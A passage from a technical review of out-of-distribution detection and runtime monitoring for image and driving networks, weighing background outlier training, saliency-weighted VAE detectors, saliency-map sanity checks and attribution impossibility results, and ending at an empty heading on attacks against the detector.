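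$$\mathcal{L}_{LF} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{z \in S} \max\big(\lVert z \rVert_2 - \mu,\; 0\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of background vectors and $\mu$ is the length below which the penalty is zero. With $\mu = 3$, a vector of length 5 has a penalty of 2 and one of length 2.5 has none.

Shortening an image's features lowers the network's confidence. Halving them roughly halves the raw scores, so scores of 8, 2, 2 and 2 become 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the first class's probability falls from over 99% to 87%. Ye and colleagues expect the network to lose confidence in the same way on unfamiliar images with similar backgrounds. On CIFAR-100, the extra training cut the energy score's FPR95 from 69.4% to 35.2%.

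The published comparisons don't isolate the effect of choosing background positions. Ye and colleagues compare the network before and after the extra training, but not with a network that shrinks features at random positions. When they raised the probability threshold on the ImageNet subset, so that more of each image counted as background, detection stayed good. They attribute this to the large amount of background in these images, but it could also mean that the exact positions matter little.

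### Patches that do not match the label

Recent work often starts from CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the most similar class description. These methods keep CLIP frozen and learn only a few vectors, called prompts, that go into the descriptions. They typically use between 1 and 16 labelled images per class.

*LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way of finding background. It compares each patch of the image with every class description and ranks the classes by similarity. If the true class is not among the top $K$, the patch counts as background. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $K$ is usually 200, so a patch in a dog picture becomes an outlier if at least 200 other labels fit it better. Training then pushes the class probabilities for these patches closer to equal.

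This measures how well a patch matches a label, so it is not a saliency map in the strict sense. CLIP bases its prediction on a separate summary of the whole image, so a patch can match the label well without influencing the prediction much.

In *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the method learns an additional prompt with no class name, meant to describe background in general. It measures each patch's similarity $s_i$ to this prompt and corrects it with the similarity to the true class:

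$$s_i' = s_i \big[(1 - p) + p\,\Delta_i\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that CLIP gives the true class, and $\Delta_i$ runs from 0 for the patch most similar to that class to 1 for the least similar. The most dog-like patch keeps 10% of its background score if $p$ is 0.9, but 80% if $p$ is 0.2, because the class similarities are then less reliable. The method also selects more patches when $p$ is high. It still scores patches by their similarity to text rather than by attribution.

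With 16 images per class, the background prompt alone had an FPR95 of 27.6% on ImageNet. Adding the correction lowered it to 27.1%, adding the flexible number of patches lowered it to 27.4%, and adding both lowered it to 25.3%. The individual gains are smaller than the variation between runs, so only the combined gain is convincing. It is also unclear how the prompt learns what background is. The printed training objective uses the prompt only to decide which patches to include, and this yes-or-no step passes no gradient back to the prompt, so the code presumably does something more.

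### When the regions are wrong

If the selected region contains part of the object, training treats familiar content as an outlier. For example, if a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, the probability of "husky" is low across the whole dog, and the rule used by Pei and by Ye and colleagues marks all of it as background. A detector trained on enough such examples would raise false alarms on huskies.

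In *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that large parts of the "background" selected by patch-to-text similarity belonged to the object, and that these errors grew as the model became less certain. Detection was also worse after training on images the model was less certain about. The selection errors may be the cause, though such images could be poor training material for other reasons.

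Yu and colleagues' remedy multiplies the outlier loss by $p$ and the classification loss by $1 - p$, so an image with $p = 0.2$ contributes little to the outlier task. In their tests with 16 images per class, the remedy cut the FPR95 of Miyai and colleagues' method from 29.5% to 26.5%. Two later papers that reran both methods found smaller gains, of 1.2 and 1.4 points. With one image per class, both papers found that the remedy made detection worse, by 1.3 and 3.2 points, whereas Yu and colleagues reported a gain of 3.9 points.

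One of these papers is by Cai, Wu and colleagues, who admit that their background prompt fails when the object resembles its surroundings or has few distinctive features.

### Backgrounds that are not neutral

The other paper, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*, addresses correctly identified backgrounds that still carry information about the class. Dogs often appear on grass, so a classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence for "dog" and then label another animal on a lawn a dog. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore penalise some background patches more than others. They find the patches with Miyai and colleagues' rule, and then weight each one by an attention score $r_i$:

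$$w_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(5\, p\, r_i)$$

They compared several sources for these weights, with 16 images per class:

| Source of the patch weights | FPR95 on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| No weighting (Miyai and colleagues' method) | 30.6 |
| Attention | 28.2 |
| Plain gradient | 32.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.8 |

The standard saliency methods all did worse than no weighting. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the gradients. The Grad-CAM result varied by more than ten points between runs, so its exact rank is unreliable.

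The attention score is an odd measure of a patch's influence, because it describes how much each patch takes from CLIP's summary of the image rather than how much it contributes to that summary. The scores also sum to 1 over the background patches, so the weights barely differ. With 100 background patches and $p = 0.9$, an average patch gets a weight of 0.51, and one with ten times the average attention gets 0.61. Much of the improvement could therefore come from roughly halving the background penalty everywhere. The comparison doesn't include a constant weight of 0.5, which would test this. If the gradient-based scores had a different scale, that could also explain part of their poor results.

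Published scores are too inconsistent to settle whether background training helps detect unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones. Cai, Wu and colleagues report an AUROC of 52.4% for their method on three such sets, which is close to chance. Li, Wu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, report 81.6% for the same method on the same sets, so the set-ups must differ in some important way.

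All of these experiments used image classifiers, and the idea is harder to apply to driving. If a saliency map for Cai and Koutsoukos's braking system correctly marks the car ahead, erasing that car leaves an empty road. A detector trained to reject that image would raise an alarm whenever the road was clear. For a steering network, the important region is often the lane markings, and erasing them leaves an unmarked road, where the car still has to steer.

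## Should a detector discount the parts of an image that the network ignores?

A detector can safely discount the parts of an image that the network ignores only if the network is right to ignore them. A saliency map cannot show whether it is, because the map indicates what the network uses, not what the task requires. Weighting by saliency therefore suppresses alarms about overlooked hazards as well as harmless distractions.

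### The relevance assumption

The argument for discounting ignored regions is that it prevents distractions like the speed-limit sign from setting off alarms that needlessly interrupt the drive. The sign changes neither the network's output nor the true distance to the car ahead, so an accurate estimate remains accurate.

But this argument needs the correct answer to stay the same as well as the output. If $f(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$ and $y(x)$ is the correct answer, the error is

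$$e(x) = |f(x) - y(x)|$$

Even a perfect saliency map shows only which pixels affect $f$ and contains no information about $y$. Suppose a network reports the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is a car 60 m away, and then a mattress falls onto the road 20 m ahead. If the network learned nothing about mattresses and still outputs 60 m, its error rises from 0 to 40 m.

The four-region example of saliency weighting shows what this does to the alarm. Put the mattress in place of the traffic sign, with the same reconstruction error (0.40) and the same saliency (0.01), and every number stays as it was:

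| Frame | Plain score | Weighted score | Is the output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 0.07 | 0.0196 | No |
| Badly copied sign | 0.45 | 0.0234 | No |
| Overlooked mattress | 0.45 | 0.0234 | Yes, by 40 m |
| Strange vehicle that the network treats as the car ahead | 0.45 | 0.2286 | Possibly |

The mattress barely changes the weighted score, so it would probably not trigger an alarm. It raises the plain score sharply, but so does the sign. No threshold on either score can separate the mattress from the sign, so a designer has to accept either a needless alarm or a missed hazard. Weighting works well for the strange vehicle because the network relies on the region it may be misreading.

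How much the mattress problem matters depends on whether another system in the car looks for debris. If one does, the distance network's detector can ignore debris. If none does, only the plain VAE would have reacted to the mattress, and the weighting removes that reaction.

### Do networks really overlook unfamiliar objects?

Object detection networks often ignore unfamiliar objects, partly because they are trained to find the listed classes and treat everything else as background. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) ran a standard object detection network, trained on driving images, on two sets of pictures showing other kinds of object. It drew no boxes on 59% of the images in one set and 45% in the other.

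A monitor that scores boxes cannot flag an object the network has not boxed. The usual AUROC and FPR95 figures leave out images without boxes, so they can look good even when the network misses most new objects. However, the images were everyday photographs, and the share of objects missed could be quite different for strange objects on a road.

Montoya and colleagues also found that unfamiliar objects resembling a training class were easier to find, but the networks more often mistook them for that class. Objects that looked very different were more likely to go unnoticed. Saliency weighting would help with the lookalikes, such as the strange vehicle in the table, but would hide the objects that look very different.

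### The invisible gorilla study

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that detectors can be worse at catching an unfamiliar feature when it doesn't resemble what the network was trained to look at. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. They trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using photographs without ink marks, and then tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink marks. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

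Most of the other detectors showed the same tendency. When ink marks and colour charts did not resemble the lesions, the average AUROC fell by 7.1 points for detectors that use the network's internal features and by 1.5 points for those that use its output. The marks also hurt the classifier's accuracy, which was 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink.

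A test on chest X-rays suggests that a network's task affects which anomalies a detector catches. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, and pasted small squares into the test images. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained again, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for the brightest squares.

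The explanation is less certain than the effect. Darkening the hearts changed both what the classifier looked for and the images that the detector learned from. Deep SVDD, which has no connection to the classifier, also did worse on marks that did not resemble the lesions, so in its case the cause must lie in the images. The only detector without a drop in any of the three skin-image tests used the reconstruction error of a diffusion model, another kind of image generator. Of the methods in the study, it is the most similar to the plain VAE.

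Some of the results are also fragile. Only 22 images had red ink alone. Hundreds had colour charts, but on those the gap for feature-based detectors was just 0.5 to 4.4 points. The researchers chose the best settings separately for each kind of mark, and with some network layers the advantage of red ink disappeared.

They traced much of the Mahalanobis detector's problem to how it measures distance. It divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction. If a feature normally varies by 3 units, a shift of 6 units adds $(6/3)^2 = 4$ to the squared distance. If another feature varies by only 0.5, a shift of 1.5 adds $(1.5/0.5)^2 = 9$. Colour changes tended to fall in the directions with a large spread, so a big change in colour could add little to the distance.

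Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors. Finding those directions required examples of unfamiliar colour charts, but the fix also worked on ink. Randomly varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, and the strongest version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

None of the 40 detectors weighted pixels by saliency, so the study is only indirect evidence about that method. It included GAIA-A, which scores attributions to inner features. On the colour charts, GAIA-A's AUROC was 50.6% for lesion-like colours and 47.7% for the others, which is about chance. Saliency weighting would, by design, introduce a bias much like the one Anthony and colleagues found, because it lowers the score of anything that has little effect on the network.

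### The wrong-questions argument and its replies

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the score can make up for features that a classifier never learned. They estimated how much information is missing by training a simple classifier on the network's internal features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector never has. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the simple classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set of unfamiliar images.

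The plain VAE avoids this limit because it works from the pixels, but saliency weighting reintroduces it. If the network extracts nothing from a region, the region gets almost no weight, however badly the VAE reconstructs it.

Li and colleagues also point out that a detector must choose which features to count before anyone knows what unfamiliar images will appear. When they chose the features using the unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but the choice did not carry over to other sets. Saliency has the same problem, because a saliency map selects features from the network's current output, which doesn't show what an unfamiliar object will look like.

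One reply accepts the argument but points to a separate fault in the testing. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector of unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class, office memos, was in the training data, so the detector was right to treat memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

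This kind of mistake does not explain the general weakness that Li and colleagues describe. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for it and got one warning, on a pair that is hard but not contaminated. In 19 clean tests, a classifier trained on labelled examples from both datasets separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched that classifier.

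Another reply is that these detectors are useful for a different task, catching the network's errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for programs that examine only the input. If a program reads the network's features or outputs, its alarm could mean either that the input is new or that the network has misread it. They would therefore use such programs to catch errors and evaluate them on how well they do so.

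### Warning of an error or warning of a new scene

A monitor for errors and a monitor for new scenes need different designs, and even a perfect version of one is a poor substitute for the other. Guérin and colleagues simulated an ideal out-of-distribution detector, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. Even when all the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images differed from the familiar ones only in brightness, blur or pixelation, the detector also rejected many correct answers.

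The table shows which goal each design serves.

| Design | Warns that the scene is new | Warns that the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | Yes, anywhere in the image | Only if something unfamiliar causes the error |
| Saliency-weighted VAE | Only in regions that the network uses | Only if the network misreads an unfamiliar region that it uses |
| VAE trained on saliency maps | Only if the map changes | Sometimes, especially with a faulty network |
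| Predictor trained on known errors | No | Yes, for errors like those in its training data |

Saliency weighting is worse than the plain VAE at recognising new scenes, which is consistent with its later alarms in the rain tests, but it should be better at ignoring changes that do not matter. It cannot warn about errors of omission, and its score does not compare the network's output with the truth.

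The choice of goal is especially important when changes to the image are mild. Li and colleagues point out that designers want networks to give the same answer despite noise or a different camera, so the output of a network that handles such changes well won't show that anything has changed. In many uses it is better to make the network robust to these changes than to raise an alarm. Training on outliers can make the network less robust. In one of their tests, it reduced a classifier's accuracy on altered images by more than 10%.

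*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a monitor that rejects the network's output if the internal features the network relies on are missing. This could catch a confident estimate from an image that looks normal but lacks the evidence the network needs. The monitor would presumably not react to a truck on the runway as long as the runway's own features were still present.

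### Weighting by unfamiliarity

A map could instead show which parts of an image make the network less reliable. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) starts from a competence score, which estimates the chance that a classifier is right. The score is the probability of the predicted class, assuming the image is familiar, multiplied by the probability that the image is familiar. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.27.

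When the score is low, they look for the regions responsible. They compare five methods, most of which first divide the image into segments:

- *Cropping* computes the score for each cell of a grid on its own.
- *Masking* hides everything except one segment.
- *Perturbation* hides one segment and checks whether the score rises.
- *Gradients* measures how strongly the score depends on the pixels in each segment.
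- *Reconstruction* hides a segment and has an autoencoder fill it in from the classifier's features. A poor result suggests an unfamiliar region.

The tests used simulated pictures of the moon with astronauts and buildings absent from training, an unseen speed limit of 20 km/h, and an unexplored part of a park. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of unfamiliar pixels the method found, followed by the percentage of familiar pixels it wrongly flagged.

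| Method | Moon | Speed limit | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 70 / 27 | 54 / 79 | 48 / 83 |
| Masking | 33 / 7 | 20 / 52 | 29 / 56 |
| Perturbation | 30 / 7 | 32 / 14 | 22 / 33 |
| Gradients | 51 / 12 | 61 / 15 | 81 / 30 |
| Reconstruction | 89 / 1 | 58 / 7 | 79 / 26 |

Reconstruction did best overall, although the park results are close and the speed-limit figures overstate its performance. Only about a quarter of the flagged pixels belonged to the unfamiliar digit, because the digit covers so few pixels.

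Pohland and Tomlin also tried ordinary saliency methods on the moon pictures. Integrated gradients marked 21% of both the unfamiliar and the familiar pixels, so its maps did not help locate the astronauts and buildings. SmoothGrad marked 18% and 14%, respectively. This is the most direct evidence here against the relevance assumption, because a detector weighted by these maps would have given the new objects little or no extra weight. The evidence comes from one simulated dataset and a classifier, not a driving network.

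Suppose a detector weighted each region by its share of the total reconstruction error, so that unfamiliar regions counted more. In the four-region example, the score would be about 0.019 for the ordinary road and 0.358 for the mattress, which is about 19 times as high. But the sign would get the same score as the mattress. Telling them apart requires information about the task, such as which pixels lie in the car's path. A detector could give those pixels a high weight regardless of how much the network relies on them, though none of these studies tested that.

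Competence maps would also need more work before they could serve as detectors. Pohland and Tomlin use the maps to explain low scores they have already computed, and they tested only classifiers. Reconstruction took 0.05 to 0.11 seconds per image on a laptop-class processor, too slow for 20 frames per second.

### Saliency as conspicuousness

In older computer-vision work, a saliency map shows what stands out in an image, independent of any network's output. *SalienDet* (Ding, Zhang and Eskandarian, 2023) uses such a map to find unknown objects on the road. It computes the map with the spectral residual method, which splits the image into patterns of different frequencies, removes the part of the spectrum that is predictable from its neighbours, and turns the remainder back into an image. This removes most of the plain road and sky and leaves the objects.

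They add this map to the camera image before an object detection network processes it. In one test, they trained the network only on cars and trucks and counted how many other labelled objects, such as cyclists and trams, it found. Its average recall was 32%, compared with 14% for a rival method designed to find objects of any class. On a larger dataset, the figures were 31% and 4%.

Ding and colleagues first trained a small network on 500 images in which the "unknown" objects were labelled, and used it to decide where to compute the saliency map. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from conspicuousness and how much from those labels. This kind of map could still help with the mattress, because it doesn't depend on what the monitored network has learned. It would not help with the sign, since road signs are designed to stand out.

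### Alarming on either score

A system could run the plain and the weighted detector together and raise an alarm if either one does. This would catch the mattress. If the two detectors have false-alarm rates of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the combined rate lies within these limits:

$$\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) \;\le\; \alpha_{\text{either}} \;\le\; \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$$

Two detectors that each raise false alarms on 1% of frames will together raise them on between 1% and 2% of frames.

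To stay at 1%, the system can double the smaller of the two p-values, which is valid however the scores are related. But a mattress with a plain p-value of 0.01 and a weighted one of 0.5 would then have a combined p-value of 0.02 and no longer trigger the alarm. Leaving the thresholds alone avoids this, but it brings back every needless alarm of the plain detector, including the one for the sign, which defeats the purpose of the weighting.

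Requiring both detectors to agree has the opposite effect. It suppresses the sign and misses the mattress.

Another option is to mix the saliency weights with equal weights, so that no region's weight is close to zero. In the four-region example, an even mixture gives the sign or the mattress a weight of 0.13 instead of 0.01. The score then rises by a factor of 3.7, compared with 1.2 under full saliency weighting and 6.4 without it. Changing the mixture adjusts the trade-off but does not remove it.

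Experiments with combined scores have had mixed results. Li and colleagues added a feature-based score to the softmax score, which improved detection for some networks on pictures of textures but showed no clear advantage on two other datasets. When Pohland and Tomlin averaged their gradient and reconstruction maps on the park images, the share of unfamiliar pixels detected rose to 90%, but the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged rose to 38%.

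Dario and colleagues built a chain of three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks the aircraft's position and angle, one checks the image for unusual properties, and one compares the network's internal features with those from its correct detections. Any of them can reject an image.

The image check alone tests brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. If each test excludes 1% of familiar images, the four together exclude between 1% and 4%. Dario and colleagues therefore judge each monitor by how many dangerous images it rejects, how many it lets through, and how many safe images it rejects, which they call the availability cost.

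The harm from a false or missed alarm also depends on how the car responds to alarms. It could slow down slightly when only the plain score is high and hand over control when the weighted score is high too. The car would then respond cautiously to the mattress instead of not responding at all, and it would slow slightly for an unfamiliar sign rather than make an emergency stop.

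## Can the saliency map be trusted on unfamiliar or tampered images?

A saliency map is least reliable on the images a detector is meant to catch, because it comes from the same network that may be failing on them. How much this matters depends on the detector's design. A detector that looks for unusual maps can work even if the maps don't explain the network's output, as long as they look different on unfamiliar images, but one that uses the map as a weight depends on it marking the right regions. Deliberately altered images could defeat either kind.

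Calibration keeps even random saliency maps from raising the false-alarm rate for a single familiar image, because the calibration scores use the same kind of weights. A poor map instead causes missed detections, which calibrating on familiar images cannot prevent.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

If a saliency map explains a network, it should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares the two networks' maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail these tests are unsuitable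 for tasks such as finding outliers in data.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight test. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU, failed it. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without a trained network.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, a bird's shape remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had random weights. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison kept the signs, but stayed high when it used absolute values. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trace such similarity to multiplying by the input, which copies the image's structure into the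 map. This is a problem for monitoring a distance network, because a detector would normally use absolute values and so discard the signs, which depend most on what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, but because the method ignores the fully connected layers, its map would change only when the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Chen, Yoon and Shao ran a small version of the label test by comparing a steering network trained on real angles with one trained on random angles, and the VisualBackProp maps differed between the two.

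*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that masking-based maps pass the weight test. I-GOS also uses masks, but it searches for a new one for every image, whereas that paper trains a model to produce them. The result is therefore encouraging but indirect evidence that I-GOS would pass.

### Why passing is weak evidence

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a useless map can pass the weight test easily. The test often compares maps by structural similarity, which depends on the covariance between matching patches. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of about zero. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the constant $c_2$ has its usual value of 0.0009, the second factor of the similarity formula is

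$$\frac{0.0009}{0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0009} \approx 0.01$$

The maps therefore look almost completely different, which counts as a pass. Plain gradients probably owe some of their success to being noisy.

A faithful map can also do badly on the weight test. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are trained or random. The lake should therefore be blank in the maps for both sets of weights, which makes the maps similar. When Binder and colleagues covered salient regions with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. For guided backpropagation, this reversed the ranking from the weight test.

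Small changes to a sanity check or a saliency method can also change whether the method passes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task, and that both plain and guided backpropagation pass a modified version of the checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) got LRP and gradient multiplied by input to pass by making all the classes compete for each pixel. The braking system's network outputs a single distance and has no competing classes, so this fix doesn't apply to it.

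The similarity measure also matters. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), randomizing all of a transformer's weights left its built-in saliency map with a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original. But the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places, and saliency-weighted detectors often use such maps as weights.

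*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a particular task. A more relevant check for a detector would be to randomise the monitored network, recompute the maps and calibration scores, and remeasure detection. If detection were just as good, the benefit could not come from what the network had learned.

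### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution methods cannot reliably show how a network responds to changes near the current input. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

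The problem appears even in a model with one input. If that input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, however $f$ behaves in between.

| Function | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 halfway, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays at 0 until 0.9, then climbs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Dips to −0.5 at 0.9, then climbs back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

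The functions with an attribution of 1 include one that ignores small changes and one that reacts strongly to them. The function with an attribution of 0 also reacts strongly to small changes. If this last function described a region of a road image, a weighted detector would discount that region even though the distance estimate was sensitive to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that any attribution value can go with any behaviour near the input, using functions simple enough for ReLU networks to represent. Suppose a user tries to tell from the attribution alone whether a network is sensitive to a feature. Over all possible networks, the worst-case results satisfy

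$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here is the chance of correctly recognising a network that reacts to the feature, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognising one that does not. Random guessing does equally well.

The theorem is less damaging to existing detectors than it sounds. It does not cover I-GOS, VisualBackProp, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, because they are not complete. Plain gradients provably give the right answer for small enough changes. The guarantee fails only in the worst case over all networks, while a detector monitors one trained network. A detector also needs only a score that is usually higher for unfamiliar images, and its developers can directly measure whether it is.

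The experiments are harder to dismiss than the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and checked whether attributions could identify the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. Gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and SHAP all performed close to chance. The tests covered individual pixels, and a detector can use larger regions, where errors on single pixels may average out. But weighting by I-GOS or SmoothGrad requires evidence that the errors do average out, and showing that the theorem doesn't apply does not provide it.

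The remedy they propose is to change the input many times and see what happens to the output. For one feature, if the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, the chance of discovering that it reacts by at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of $\delta$ is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

after $n$ evaluations. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give a 92% chance. For ten pixels varied together, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 evaluations for a chance above 90%. At the distance network's 3.9 ms per pass, running them one after another would take 78 seconds.

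*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are correlated and equally good models rely on different ones, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at once. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so two equally accurate distance networks might produce different maps of the same road. Averaging over models gives a more stable ranking, but a detector should follow the network driving the car. Instability across networks is therefore acceptable here, but it means developers have to repeat their detection tests after retraining.

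### Maps of unfamiliar images

Several studies, including the work on ThirdEye, GAIA and *NERO*, found that saliency maps become scattered or lose their focus on the object when the image is unfamiliar. Schwinn and colleagues' gradient analysis uses a related effect, the weaker agreement between the maps of different classes. This disorder helps a detector that looks for odd maps, but it distorts the weights of a saliency-weighted VAE.

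The four-region example shows by how much. When a strange vehicle takes the place of the car ahead, the VAE copies it badly, and a good map gives that region a weight of 0.55:

| Map of the frame with the strange vehicle | Weights for sky, sign, road, vehicle | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Good map | 0.04, 0.01, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.2286 |
| Evenly scattered map | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.1125 |
| Map focused on the sky | 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.0223 |
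| Ordinary road, good map | 0.04, 0.01, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.0196 |

If the saliency is spread evenly over the image, the score of the frame with the strange vehicle halves but stays well above that of an ordinary road, because equal weights turn the detector back into a plain VAE. If the map concentrates on the wrong place, the frame scores only 14% more than an ordinary road and would probably not raise an alarm. Dividing the map by its total also removes any overall dimming, which might otherwise have been a warning.

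It is unclear how often saliency maps highlight the wrong place, and the best recent evidence comes from a study of sound recordings. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 4,327 normal recordings of a wood-planing machine. They used six kinds of map to locate the faults in 46 abnormal recordings, in which experts had marked when a board broke, jammed or had an uneven thickness.

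Except for the plain map of reconstruction errors, the maps were often scattered or focused on irrelevant parts of the recording. Plain gradients matched the experts' marks best, with an F-score of 0.63, but the error map was the most reliable across both tests. Grad-CAM did worst. One of the tests favours the error map, because it replaces the parts a map highlights with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how far the reconstruction error falls. The maps also explain the anomaly detector's score, not the output of a separate monitored network. Still, the results give reason to ask whether multiplying a VAE's errors by a gradient-based map makes them less informative.

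### Masked images are unfamiliar too

Some methods compute a saliency map by hiding parts of the image and measuring how the network's output changes. The altered images are themselves out-of-distribution, so the network may respond to their strangeness as well as to the missing content. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in three such methods: occlusion, which slides a patch across the image; RISE, which uses random masks; and LIME, which fits a simple model to the altered images. A network can give an unfamiliar masked image a confident label, and the method then assigns importance to the wrong regions.

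Their correction multiplies each prediction by an "inlier score", which estimates how familiar the masked image is. Let $h$ be the similarity between an image's features and those of its closest class. For an image $x$, a masked copy $P$ and a fully masked copy $g$,

$$s_P = \frac{h(P) - h(g)}{h(x) - h(g)}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. If the original has a similarity of 0.8, the fully masked copy 0.2 and the masked copy 0.5, the inlier score is 0.5. A predicted probability of 0.9 for the masked copy then counts as 0.45. Qiu and colleagues report better maps with all three methods, especially on degraded images.

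The correction is a poor foundation for an out-of-distribution detector because it already contains one. It also treats the original image as the standard of familiarity, since $s_x$ is always 1. If the original shows a deer and the network has never seen one, the formula measures how much each masked copy resembles that deer, so the scale no longer measures familiarity to the network.

I-GOS has a similar problem, although it replaces pixels with blurred ones to avoid the hard edges that black patches create. A distance network trained on clear images might treat a blurred patch of road as fog. If its estimate jumps, the mask marks that patch as influential even if the network barely used it in the original image. Integrated gradients also evaluate the network on faded images that no camera would record. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and VisualBackProp avoid this problem because they use only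 the real image.

The problem also affects the tests that rank saliency methods. The deletion scores on which I-GOS did so well come from partly blurred images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value can confound such tests, which led researchers to use replacements closer to real images. Qiu and colleagues also add their inlier score to the test, but Qi and colleagues' original comparison does not correct for the problem.

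### Changing the map on purpose

Small, deliberate changes to an image can alter its saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues cite two groups who manipulated explanations this way, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites two more, who used changes too small for people to see. In the best-known version, the map highlights a different part of the image while the model's output stays the same.

This gives a saliency-weighted detector a weakness that the plain VAE doesn't have. Moving the weight away from a badly reconstructed region lowers the score and can prevent an alarm, while moving it towards a harmless but unfamiliar sign raises the score and can cause a needless alarm. A detector that scores the maps themselves is more directly exposed because the map is its only input.

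The reconstruction error gives little protection against tiny changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 adds about 0.001 to a pixel's squared error on average if the change is unrelated to the existing error, while the ordinary road in the four-region example already has an error of 0.02. The painted lines in Cai and Koutsoukos's test were large, visible shapes, so detecting them is little evidence that changes this small would be detected.

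### Attacks on the detector itself

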